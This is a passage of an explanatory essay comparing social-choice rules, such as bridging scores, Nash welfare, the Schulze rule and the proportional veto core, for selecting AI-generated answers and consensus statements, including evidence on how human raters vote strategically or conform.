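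The problem of comparing people's scales also applies to factions. If members of A approve of things less readily than members of B, A's approval rate will usually be lower, so minimum group approval will mostly follow A's opinions. The product of the groups' approval rates is less sensitive to this difference. Halving A's approval rate for every item halves every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, just as changing the units of one person's scale doesn't change the ranking by Nash welfare. Community Notes corrects for each rater's leniency, while Remesh and Polis use the approval rates as they are.

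### Who gains under each rule

| Rule | Whose views it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval | The larger faction | It has the most votes to give |
| Equal weight for each group | Each member of the smaller faction | With 70 and 30 raters, one approval moves the smaller faction's rate 2.3 times as far |
| Egalitarian rule for individuals | The most dissatisfied individual | Only the lowest rating counts |
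| Single viewpoint scale | Raters near the middle of the scale | The model can't attribute their enthusiasm to viewpoint |
| Reported distribution | Whoever chose the panel | The shares reflect the panel's make-up |

These advantages depend on who rates an item and how they vote. Under total approval, a small faction can decide the result when the larger one is divided. On a single scale, raters in the middle have the greatest advantage when most of an item's raters come from one side. When equal numbers of people from both ends have rated the item, their votes count about as much as votes from the middle.

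The advantage of being a smaller faction also goes only to groups that the rule defines as factions. Members of any other minority count as ordinary members of whichever faction they are in.

### A minority on both sides of the main divide

Suppose that 50 raters are on the left and 50 on the right, and that 10 on each side belong to the same small religious community. An answer mocks the community's customs. The 20 members disapprove of it and the other 80 raters approve. Approval is 80% on each side, so the answer appears to have strong cross-faction agreement. Its midpoint, minimum and product are the same as for an answer that 10 unconnected people on each side happened to dislike.

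The community loses influence because it is divided between the factions. If all 20 members were on the left, minimum group approval would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, the left's approval rate, with the same number of objectors. If the designer treated the community as a third group, as Konya and colleagues did with Palestinian citizens of Israel, minimum group approval would be zero.

Polis could find the community without anyone naming it, but only if the community's votes differ enough from everyone else's. Suppose there are 20 other items, of which 18 divide left from right and 2 divide the community from everyone else. If each person departs from their usual pattern on one vote in ten, a rough calculation gives a silhouette coefficient of about 0.8 for two clusters, left and right. Splitting these by religion into four clusters gives less than 0.6. Polis would therefore report two groups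 and miss the community.

Averaging over every split reflects the community's objection only slightly. With minimum approval as the score, the answer gets 0.80 on each of the 18 political splits and 0 on each of the 2 religious ones, for an average of 0.72. An answer with 20 scattered objectors would get 0.80. Pairwise disagreement gives less weight to uneven splits, so the difference is smaller, 0.58 against 0.62. A complaint from a small community therefore has little effect on the score unless many of the items concern it.

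Adding a second scale to Community Notes could separate the community from other raters, but the usual test for adding one, average prediction error, might not detect the need. In the example, a model with only a political scale would predict the two religious items badly, but this would add at most 0.016 to its squared error averaged over all 20 items. The Birdwatch team found that a second scale improved predictions only slightly, which shows that no second division mattered much to the average rating. A division could still matter a great deal on a few notes. Andreou and Sirivianos later found evidence of a second divide, which suggests that one scale misses something.

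In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose a different approach for social media that treats each person as a member of many overlapping communities, some defined by explicit affiliation and others by shared attitudes. Each community has its own internal divisions, and the platform would label a post with the communities it bridges. The religious community in the example could then have its own bridging score, based on agreement between its left-wing and right-wing members, and the mocking answer would score badly.

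This works better for a feed, which can show different posts to different people, than for a single reward used to train one model for everyone. Weyl and colleagues would let people and communities pay to give more weight to content they value, with subsidies for communities that are new or poorly served. Whoever set the subsidies would partly decide which small communities had influence.

### Choosing the divisions

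Data can show which divisions exist and how stable they are. A developer could cluster raters using a random half of the items, then check whether the clusters predict who disapproves of items in the other half. The developer could also repeat the clustering on different samples of raters. If the winning answer keeps changing, the clusters are too unreliable to support a bridging score.

Such tests are better at finding large, frequent divisions, so they would still overlook the religious community. To check for a group like this, a developer has to recruit its members deliberately and compare their approval of the chosen answers with everyone else's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 80% approval on one answer, the developer needs about 40 members of the group and 40 other raters. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel would need about 2,000 people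 to include 40 of its members.

The French and Seattle tests compare rankings with each other, so they can't show which ranking people would accept. The most informative experiment would choose answers using each method separately (named groups, clusters, a learned scale and an average over every split), then show them to people who had no part in the choice. These people should include members of groups that none of the methods had recognised. If naming the religious community as a group led to answers that pleased its members much more and everyone else only slightly less, that would be a strong reason to name it.

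The same experiment might find an equally large gap between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. Few would think that either of these groups deserves a veto too. To decide which groups should have one, the developer has to judge what each group stands to lose and whether its members can avoid the answers they dislike. A user can ask for a shorter answer, but a member of the religious community can't stop other people from receiving the answer that mocks it.

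## Whether the choice of rule changes the result

In practice, one candidate answer may be best under every rule, even though it is easy to invent three answers on which the rules disagree. A developer could then use whichever rule is easiest to apply. Systems that write consensus statements, short texts that a divided group might accept, are a good way to test this. They produce several candidates for the same group, so researchers can apply different rules to the same people's judgments.

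### Welfare functions in small groups

Bakker and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that newer models have since surpassed. Across training and testing, 3,211 people in the United Kingdom took part in 746 groups of four or five. For each policy question, such as whether to lower the speed limit, the language model wrote 16 candidate statements based on the members' written opinions. The reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and the system kept the candidate with the highest welfare. The members then rated that statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

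In the main tests, the system chose the candidate statement with the highest average predicted score. Groups preferred its statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. Participants preferred their favourite of its statements to the best opinion from another member 65% of the time. On questions that divided the group, the system found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds. The same language model did so in 32% of rounds when it wrote statements without choosing among 16 candidates, so choosing among candidates seems to have helped.

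The choice of rule made little measurable difference in a further experiment by Bakker and colleagues, which compared statements chosen for the highest average, product or minimum of their ratings. No rule did best by its own standard. The only reliable difference was that, unexpectedly, statements chosen for their average had a higher minimum rating than those chosen for their minimum.

Bakker and colleagues print an example of one group's ratings that shows how different rules can give the same result. The group rated statements from different versions of the system about whether to ban smoking at home. Three members opposed a ban and one wanted it.

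| Statement | Ratings | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not at home | 5, 7, 3, 7 | **5.5** | **3** |
| Ban it at home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ban it at home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The first statement wins under the average, minimum and product rules. The member who wanted a ban still disagreed with it and liked the apparent compromise about children even less, so agreement between the rules does not mean that the minority got what it wanted.

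### Explanations for the null result

One explanation is that the candidates were too similar. The same model wrote all 16 from the same opinions, so they may have differed more in how sensible and clear they were than in whom they favoured. A clearer statement raises everyone's rating, so it raises both the average and the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, since choosing by average had already raised the minimum.

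To estimate roughly how strong the effect could be, suppose half of the variation in each member's scores comes from a quality that all members value equally, and the other half is personal. If the scores are normally distributed, the average and the minimum in a group of five have a correlation of about 0.91 across candidates.

The groups were also small. Even if the members' scores had nothing in common, the correlation in a group of five would be about 0.67, because each member contributes a fifth of the average. In a group of 100, it would be 0.23. But larger groups would not lower the correlation if candidates still differed mainly in quality. If members share half of the variation in their scores, the correlation in a group of 100 is again about 0.92.

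Noisy predictions are a third possibility. The reward model's predictions must have been of some use, since choosing among 16 candidates raised agreement. But they may have been accurate enough to find a widely liked statement and still too noisy to find the one that the unhappiest member minds least, because a single error can determine the minimum rating, while errors partly cancel in an average.

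The training data made this worse for the egalitarian rule. The reward model learned from about 10,000 pairs of statements that the same person had rated at least two points apart. Such pairs don't set a common level for different people's scores, so the model could score every statement too low by the same amount for one member. The egalitarian rule would then keep choosing statements to please that member, while the average would still rank the statements in the same order. This could explain why choosing by average produced the higher minimum.

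The experiment cannot rule out a small difference between the rules, but leaving someone's opinion out of the input had a clearer effect than changing the rule. The researchers sometimes withheld a member's opinion from the language model, and those members rated the resulting statement about half a point lower than members whose opinions the model received.

### The Habermas Machine and the Schulze rule

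Some of the same researchers then built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024). It replaces the welfare function with a vote and adds a round in which members criticise a statement and the system revises it.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the two levels of voting. The language model writes 16 statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system keeps the winner under the Schulze rule. It repeats this until it has four statements. The members themselves then rank the four, and the Schulze rule picks the final one. Errors in the predicted rankings can therefore affect which statements reach the members, but not the last vote.

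The Schulze rule first counts how many people prefer each statement to each other statement. If one statement beats every other head to head, it wins. If there is a cycle, the rule compares chains of victories, measuring the strength of each chain by its narrowest victory.

In the earlier cycle, for example, 65 of the 100 raters prefer P to Q, 75 prefer Q to R, and 60 prefer R to P. R's direct victory over P has a strength of 60, but the chain from P through Q to R has a strength of 65, so P ranks above R. P also ranks above Q, since its direct victory has a strength of 65 and the chain from Q through R to P has a strength of only 60, so P wins.

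This method needs only rankings, so nobody has to compare one voter's scores with another's. It is also *clone-proof*, which means that if a language model writes many copies of one statement and every voter treats them as interchangeable, the copies neither help nor hurt that statement's chances. This is useful because models often produce near-copies.

The Schulze rule is majoritarian, however. A statement that more than half of the voters rank first wins, no matter how much the others dislike it. In the earlier example with five raters, the rule would pick statement S, which four raters love and the fifth gives the lowest possible rating.

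Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when members only shared their opinions. These results support AI mediation as a whole but not the Schulze rule in particular, because the human mediators' statements differed from the system's in authorship and style as well as in selection method.

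Tessler and colleagues also looked for the minority's influence on the final text. They split each group by members' first answers to the question and converted every opinion and the winning statement into lists of numbers representing their meaning. Then they estimated which mixture of the opinions best matched the winning statement. Minority opinions had a noticeable weight in the mixture, and the researchers conclude that the system did more than appeal to the majority.

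This is good evidence that the text reflected minority opinions, but weaker evidence that the minority accepted it, since a statement can describe an objection at length and then reject it. The minority's influence may also have come from the language model, which is given every opinion before anyone votes. A majoritarian rule can only choose among the drafts, so if they all mention the minority's concerns, the winner will too.

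### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues object that an average across groups does not protect the minority in any particular group. They propose the *proportional veto core*, a guarantee that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Each coalition of voters may block a share of the statements that matches its share of the voters.

The core consists of the statements that no coalition of voters can block. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than 70% of all the statements available. If the members rank the statements alike, they can block roughly their worst 30%.

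Any set of voters can form a coalition, so nobody has to name factions or find clusters. This would help the religious community in the earlier example, whose 20 members were split evenly between left and right. They make up 20% of the raters, so they could block the answer that mocks their customs if all 20 preferred each of more than 80% of the available answers to it.

A group can find a statement in the core by elimination. If the list of statements is finite, the program picks a voter at random, removes that voter's least favourite statement, and repeats until one is left. Members of a small coalition get few turns, but they can use each one to remove the statement the coalition likes least.

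Chooi and colleagues use an extreme example to show how the veto core differs from the Schulze rule. A language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters see no difference between the neutral statements, and a slight majority prefers the insult. Because the Schulze rule is clone-proof, it treats the 99 neutral statements much like one, and the insult wins. Under the veto core, any coalition with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer the 99 neutral statements. The majority can't block a neutral statement, because the insult is the only statement it prefers to that one.

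The veto core's result depends on how many statements of each kind the model writes. If it wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, a coalition of 51% that preferred the insults could block the neutral one, but the other 49% could not block the insults. This gives power to whoever trains or prompts the model. Clone-proofness is a defence against being flooded with similar statements in this way. Chooi and colleagues reply that this defence is brittle because it covers only statements that every voter treats alike. They accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable, and suggest drawing each statement from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter.

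### Results from simulated voters

To compare rules, Chooi and colleagues measure how far a statement falls outside the core. A coalition of 30% gains the power to block the winning statement when it prefers 70% of the available statements to that one. If it prefers 85%, the excess is 15 percentage points. The *critical ε* of a statement is the largest such excess for any coalition, or zero if no coalition exceeds its threshold, so lower values are better.

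They simulated 100 voters with a language model, giving it a description of a different person each time. The model wrote one statement for each person and ranked all 100 statements from each person's viewpoint. Each rule picked a winner using only 20 voters and 20 statements, but the researchers measured the winner against the full set. They repeated this 40 times per topic. The table gives the average critical ε in percentage points for three of the six topics. Veto by consumption always picks from the core of the statements and voters it is given. Borda gives a statement a point for each statement ranked below it, and plurality counts only first choices.

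| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | **0.08** | **0.00** | **0.14** |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.28 |
| New statement by a language model that sees the topic only | 1.03 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| New statement by a model that sees the 20 statements | 0.55 | 1.08 | 2.38 |
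| New statement by a model that sees the statements and rankings | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

The rules pick different statements, but the gap between Schulze and the veto rule is small in absolute terms. Even on abortion, the Schulze winner exceeded a coalition's limit by only about one point on average. The insult example could happen, but these simulations suggest it is not typical when each statement comes from a different voter's viewpoint.

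Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. With so many statements, first choices are scattered, so a statement can win with a few first-choice votes even if most voters rank it low. The choice between plurality and almost any other rule therefore matters much more than the choice between Schulze and Borda.

The language models' new statements on abortion did well when the voters were varied, but not when all of them were conservative. With conservative voters, the model that saw only the topic had an average critical ε of 27.8 points, worse than the 17.5 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced this to 10.7, while veto by consumption scored 0.1. A developer who asks a model for common ground without describing the voters may therefore get a statement that suits a different population.

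The elimination method also worked with much less data than the theory requires. The formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements to guarantee a critical ε of at most 10 points with 95% probability. In the simulations, the veto rule stayed far below that limit with 20 statements.

A language model simulated all of these voters, and it may have made their opinions too predictable. Chooi and colleagues therefore also ran the standard voting rules on real preference data from PrefLib, a public library. The rules ranked in the same order, with Borda closest to the core and plurality furthest from it. This supports the ranking, and the French election tests support the claim that bridging scores can disagree, but neither dataset involved people judging consensus statements.

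### Searching for a statement word by word

If 16 candidates are too alike for the rule to matter, a program can instead apply the rule while it writes the statement. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) represent each participant by a language model that is given that person's opinion. They assume that a word suits the participant better if this model assigns it a higher probability of coming next. Their program keeps the four partial statements that are best for the worst-off participant, extends each by another word or piece of a word, and repeats.

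A program that evaluates only the next word may choose vague, empty phrases because nobody objects to them. Evaluating several words ahead helps to avoid this, because the program can choose a controversial opening if a qualification later in the sentence makes the whole more acceptable.

Blair and Larson tested the method on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They scored each statement by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it was under the least satisfied participant's model (lower is better). Their search scored 2.87 on average, while picking the best of four complete statements scored 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine that used the same small language model scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69.

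These differences are large, but the test favours the search because the researchers judged it by the same kind of score it optimised. Blair and Larson also point out that the original machine's statements came from a different language model, so their style alone could make them score worse. In a check against 42 real people's ratings of statements about abortion, the likelihood scores predicted agreement better when the model was given more of a person's opinion, but the correlation was fairly low even with the full opinion. Nobody has yet shown that the people themselves would prefer the statements this search finds.

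In a smaller simulation, the choice of rule mattered more as participants disagreed more, which might explain why the rules give different results in some groups and not in others. Blair and Larson gave artificial participants preferences over short sequences and gradually made those preferences more extreme. They compared the sequence that had the highest total benefit to a lottery that maximised Nash welfare. As polarisation rose, coalitions could gain more by rejecting that sequence and using their proportional share of a lottery instead, but they could never gain by rejecting the Nash lottery.

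### Results from real votes and ratings

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models support deliberation. There is more evidence from people's judgments of opinions and AI answers, and researchers can apply several rules to those judgments after collecting them.

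*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) uses discussions on Remesh in which Americans wrote and voted on opinions about the right to protest. The task was to choose a few opinions to represent everyone. A program predicted the missing votes, as is usual on Remesh.

When a rule selects several opinions, the majority's choices can fill every place. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of the same five opinions and the other 40 all approve of a different five. A rule that picks the five opinions with the most approvals takes all of them from the first set, so 40 people approve of nothing selected. A standard called *justified representation* prevents this. When five opinions are selected to represent 100 people, it requires that any 20 people who all approve of the same opinion include someone who approves of at least one selected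 opinion.

On the two most controversial questions, selecting opinions by total approvals did about as badly as random selection, or worse, at including an opinion that each person approved of. Bridging across political groups did better. Rules based on justified representation generally did best when there were only a few places to fill. Bridging found the opinion with the most support across political groups, while the representation rules did about as well as total approval on that measure. Hafid and colleagues found no rule that was best on every measure, partly because several rules directly optimise one of the measures.

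How well people were represented depended on the question as well as the rule. All the rules did better on less controversial questions, where five randomly chosen opinions left fewer than 5% of people unrepresented. Hafid and colleagues found similar results in data from an online citizens' assembly in the UK, where no program had to fill in missing votes.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to labelling AI answers. The paper is about which options a society should permit, so a rule may accept any number of them. One of its datasets, CoVal, contains 319 cases in which raters ranked four AI answers to an ethical request and could mark any answer as unacceptable.

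Dong and colleagues compare a majority rule, which accepts every answer that at least half of the raters find acceptable, with a version of the veto core in which raters can help block only answers they find unacceptable. With four answers, more than a quarter of the raters can together block an answer if they all find it unacceptable and rank it last. The veto rule may also accept an answer that most raters find unacceptable, because those raters may not agree on a better one.

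| Data | Cases where majority rule accepts an option that the veto rule blocks | Cases where the veto rule accepts an option that fewer than half approve of |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical requests | 50 of 319 | 52 of 319 |
| Surveys during political elections | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Priorities for kidney patients | 37 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Policies for self-driving cars | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

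In the last two datasets, the researchers used real people's stated or estimated priorities to calculate which options they would approve, instead of using actual votes.

For the AI answers, the 50 cases and the 52 may overlap, so the two rules accepted different sets of answers in between 52 and 102 cases (16–32%). The kidney and self-driving cases had 100 options each instead of four, which gave the rules many more chances to disagree.

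Even when the rules differ, they may both accept the same answer. In 175 of the 319 cases, there was at least one answer that no rater had marked as unacceptable, and both rules accept any such answer. A developer who needs only one reply could use it and avoid the dispute. The count of 175 probably overstates the agreement, because marking was optional and some raters may not have marked answers they found unacceptable.

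Dong and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies both sides. It compares the size of a coalition with the number of raters who approve of the answer, not the total number of raters. An answer needs the approval of at least half of the raters, and a small coalition has only slightly more power than under the ordinary veto. With four answers, just over a fifth of the raters can block an answer that they all reject and rank last. In the tests, this rule protected minorities while accepting roughly as many options as majority rule.

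### An experiment with rules that disagree

The 2022 experiment left it to chance whether the rules would favour different candidates, and a better test would ensure that they did. Researchers could use answers collected beforehand to form groups of ten people, with seven on one side of an issue and three on the other. People and several language models would write 30 candidate statements, including some that favoured each side and some meant to satisfy both.

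Each member would rate and rank all 30 statements. The researchers would then find the winner under each of five rules (average, minimum, Schulze, bridging and the veto core) and keep the rounds in which the winners differed. The three minority members are 30% of the group, so under the veto core they could block a statement if they all preferred the same 22 others to it.

A new group with the same seven-to-three split should judge the winning statements, because each rule would otherwise benefit from chance variation in the first group's ratings. The new members would rate every winning statement without knowing which rule had chosen it, and say whether they would accept it as the group's statement. If the difference between one person's ratings of two statements has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study with about 70 minority members would have an 80% chance of detecting an average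 difference of half a point. It would need more if members of the same group tended to react alike.

The researchers should also apply the rules to a reward model's predictions for the first groups. If the rules pick different winners from real ratings but equally popular winners from predictions, noisy predictions probably explain the null result of 2022. To test whether the similarity of the candidates explains that result, they could run the same rules on 30 statements from a single model. A developer could also learn from those ordinary rounds how often the choice of rule changes the winner.

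## How raters adapt to the rule

Raters who know how a rule uses their ratings may change them to help their side, to help the group find the right answer, or to protect their own standing on the platform. A rule that works well on honest ratings can then give poor results. The comparisons so far do not account for this, because they treat ratings as the same under every rule.

### Honest voting under majority rule and unanimity

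Majority vote between two options gives a partisan rater no reason to lie. Her vote matters only when the other votes are tied or nearly tied, and then voting for her side can only help it. With a third option, she may have a reason to lie, because if her favourite has no chance, she may do better by backing her second choice. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more options can win, any rule that picks one winner from rankings without using chance either rewards misreporting in some cases or always follows the same person. Following one randomly chosen rater gives raters no reason to misreport.

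Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that it may not be rational for everyone to vote honestly, even when there are only two options and all the voters want the better one. A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, and the way the others must have voted for that to happen is evidence about which option is better. A rater who wants the right answer may therefore have a reason to vote against her own judgement. The jury theorem for honest voters doesn't tell us how rational voters would behave.

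For example, three lenient raters might judge a set of claims, half of which are true. To each rater, 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones seem true. If a claim seems true to one of them, the odds are 1.8 to 1 that it is. But her vote decides the outcome only if the other two disagree, which happens on 18% of true claims and 50% of false ones. In those cases, the odds that the claim is true are 1.8 × 18/50, or about 0.65 to 1. The claim is more likely to be false, so she should vote "false".

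If only one of the three raters always votes "false", the panel's accuracy rises from 74% to 78%. If all three do, the panel rejects every claim and is right only half the time. The panel can avoid this problem by accepting a claim only when all three vote "true". Each rater then does best by voting honestly, and the panel is right 80% of the time.

For some raters, a unanimity rule can make honest voting irrational. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. Suppose each of 12 jurors has a private impression that is right 80% of the time, half of defendants are guilty, and jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90% sure of guilt. A juror's vote matters only if the other 11 vote "guilty". If those 11 are voting honestly, their votes are overwhelming evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own impression is that the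 defendant is innocent should vote "guilty" too.

The other jurors can reason the same way, so their "guilty" votes are weaker evidence than they seem. In equilibrium, where no juror gains by changing strategy alone, jurors whose impression is "innocent" still vote "guilty" about 58% of the time.

| Votes needed to convict | Voting | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
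| 12 of 12 | Honest | About 4 in a billion | 93% |
| 12 of 12 | Strategic | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12 | Honest, which is also an equilibrium | 0.4% | 2% |

Strategic voting under unanimity therefore leads juries to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones than they would under a simple majority. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also showed that a larger jury can convict more innocent people. In this example, the rate of wrongful conviction under unanimity rises from 0.5% with six jurors to 0.7% with 12.

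These results depend on the details of the procedure. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication among jurors to the model. It finds conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people on a similar task. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the theory well, but group decisions differed from its predictions.

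A bridging rule with a high threshold is similar to requiring both factions to approve. A rater who cares about accuracy might reason that her approval matters only if the other side already approves, treat that approval as evidence that the note is accurate, and approve a note she doubts. Approval from both sides would then be weaker evidence of accuracy than if raters had reported their own judgments. The effect is probably small on Community Notes, because a volunteer would find it hard to tell how close a note is to the threshold.

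### Exaggerated scores

Under a welfare rule, a rater can gain by claiming a stronger preference than she has. In the earlier five-rater example, the first four raters each gave statements S, T and U scores of 7, 5 and 6, and the fifth gave them 1, 4 and 2. A single false score can change the winner under each of the three rules.

| Rule | Honest winner | False score | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
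| Highest average | S | The fifth rater gives U a 7 instead of a 2 | U, by 6.2 to 5.8 |
| Highest product | U | The fifth rater gives T a 7 instead of a 4 | T, by 4,375 to 2,592 |
| Highest minimum | T | One of the first four gives T a 1 instead of a 5 | U, by 2 to 1 |

In every row, the rater who misreports gets a statement she prefers to the one that wins when everyone reports honestly. Measuring fallbacks does not remove the incentive to misreport, because the fifth rater could still make T win under Nash welfare by overstating her score for a refusal.

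The rules differ more when everyone exaggerates. If all the raters use only 1 and 7, the average and the product both rank statements by how many raters gave them a 7. They lose the information about strength of feeling that was the reason for using them, but the result still reflects what many people want. The egalitarian rule does much worse. If each rater gives a 7 to her favourite and a 1 to everything else, every statement ties with a minimum of 1 unless all the raters share a favourite.

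When ratings are combined into one score for a single answer, a developer can reduce exaggeration by using the median instead of the average. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves a 5 and the group's average is 4. She can pull the average towards 5 by entering a 7. If the median is 4, her 5 is already above it, so raising it to a 7 has no effect. But the median, like majority vote, gives no extra weight to people who feel strongly.

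### Contributors' standing on Community Notes

Community Notes gives raters a personal reason to predict a note's final status. In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes only after reaching five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status of "helpful" or "not helpful" and falls when it conflicts. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022), the company extended the requirement to existing contributors on 21 December and said it had greatly improved the average note.

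Contributors have a separate helpfulness score, which affects whether their ratings count in the second round of scoring. According to the Community Notes documentation, a rating normally affects this score only if it was made before the note first received a final status. Contributors therefore cannot improve the score by copying a published result, but they can still try to predict it.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs of this in public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. The public data do not include raters' viewpoint factors, so the researchers estimated them week by week with the platform's code. They split the data at 1 October 2022 and called raters on the less populated side of the viewpoint scale the minority.

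| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters from zero | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between a rater's match with a note's viewpoint and her rating of it | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The correlation comes from 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, so new arrivals cannot directly explain its fall. To separate changes in behaviour from changes in membership, Alimohammadi and colleagues also compared people active before October with those who joined between October and January. The earlier group's factors moved about 0.05 towards the majority on average, while the newcomers' barely moved.

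Minority raters also moved away from controversial topics, such as politics and international conflicts. Among 1,052 people active before the change, the share of minority raters' activity that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters between the 12 weeks before the change and the 12 weeks after. Their total activity did not fall, so they seem to have changed what they rated rather than given up. They may have done this because a divisive note is less likely to reach a final status, and a rating earns nothing if the note never reaches one.

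Controversial posts gained less from the programme over the same period. The share whose first note eventually became "helpful" rose from 6.1% to 12.6%, compared with a rise from 6.2% to 19.9% for posts on other topics. Twitter relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, which may explain why both figures rose.

### Whether the scoring rule caused the change

Conformity would produce this pattern, but so could other changes. In its September announcement, Twitter also promised to add contributors and show notes more widely. Elon Musk bought the company in late October, and the United States held midterm elections in November. Any of these could have changed who rated notes and what the notes were about. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparisons between topics descriptive.

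The comparison of earlier and newer contributors is weaker evidence than it seems. Newcomers needed a Rating Impact of five from the start, while existing contributors faced this requirement only from 21 December. Newcomers therefore had the stronger incentive for most of the period in which the earlier group moved further. They may have conformed from their first rating, leaving no shift to observe. The model's penalties also keep new raters' factors near zero until they have rated enough notes, so the two groups' factors could move differently even if nobody changed their behaviour.

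Raters were also under pressure before October, because Birdwatch already dropped those whose ratings too rarely matched its provisional labels. The study suggests that conformity is plausible and large enough to worry about, but it doesn't establish how much of the shift the new requirement caused.

If raters do conform, recruiting more of them will not correct the result. In the model that Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, a rater reports

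ρ × her own judgement + (1 − ρ) × the result she expects,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and falls as a note becomes more controversial. If her own judgement is 0.2, she expects 0.8, and ρ is 0.7, she reports 0.38. Other raters expect much the same result, so they shift towards it too, and averaging over them does not cancel the shift. The researchers prove that some notes' estimated helpfulness then stays wrong however many people rate them.

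Conformity would also distort a reported distribution, which is partly meant to show how large the minority is. Accuracy rules can also pressure raters to conform if they weight raters by agreement with the consensus and the raters know it.

### Rewarding consistency instead of agreement

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to consistent raters, even if they usually disagree with the majority. Their method first fits the standard model, which allows for each rater's leniency and viewpoint. It then runs the model again, weighting each rater by one divided by the average squared difference between her ratings and the first run's predictions. A rater who is typically off by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, while one who is typically off by 0.4 gets 6.25.

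On ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, the researchers used each week's estimates to predict the next week's ratings. Their method reduced the average error by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. This tests how well the method predicts ratings, not whether the notes it favours are accurate. A rater who follows a party line on every note may be easier to predict than one who considers each note carefully, and would then get more weight.

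The method is easy to adopt because it needs no items with known answers, and it removes the direct reward for matching the final result. Alimohammadi and colleagues applied it to ratings that people had made under the existing rules, so they leave open whether contributors would respond by rating more honestly.

### Coordinated rating

Organised groups may try to change a note's status by coordinating their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least 20 cases in which two Telegram channels urged subscribers to rate notes as unhelpful. Bridging is meant to make such campaigns harder.

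*Gaming Consensus*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that the core algorithm does not provide this protection by itself. Using historical data from the platform, the researchers concluded that small coordinated groups could fake agreement and push up to about a tenth of lower-quality notes over the threshold.

That figure does not measure how vulnerable Community Notes is today, because the analysis leaves out the components that X and Meta add to deal with abuse, targeted manipulation and organised groups of contributors. The researchers have also built further protections into X's system. Their result is more relevant to a developer who copies the published formula without those safeguards. It also doesn't show that majority vote would resist coordination better. The Birdwatch team adopted bridging because majority vote was vulnerable to coordination.

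### Paid panels

A randomly drawn panel makes coordination much harder because its members don't choose what to rate. Suppose a pool of 100,000 people includes an organised group of 1,000. If the raters are volunteers, all 1,000 can rate the same note. A random panel of 40 would include 0.4 of them on average, and the chance of three or more is under 1%. Assigning items also stops raters from avoiding divisive topics to protect their records.

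If pay depends on agreement, raters still face pressure to conform, and Munir and colleagues warn that they may guess what the client wants. A developer can instead pay a fixed amount per item and use repeated items or questions with clear answers to detect carelessness.

A panel member can still exaggerate because she cares about the outcome. The jury experiments also suggest that people may vote strategically under unanimity even when they have no lasting reputation to protect. A developer could make strategic rating harder by keeping the threshold secret, but then outsiders could not check the rule. X publishes its algorithm and data partly to allow such checks.

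Panels are not necessarily too expensive. At the roughly nine cents per rating that Allen and colleagues paid, having a panel of 40 rate each of 60,000 notes a month would cost about $216,000 a month. That rate paid for a quick judgement of a headline and opening lines, so checking a note's sources would cost more. Recruiting each panel would also take time, and a late note does less to slow the spread of a false post.

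### Testing which rule degrades least

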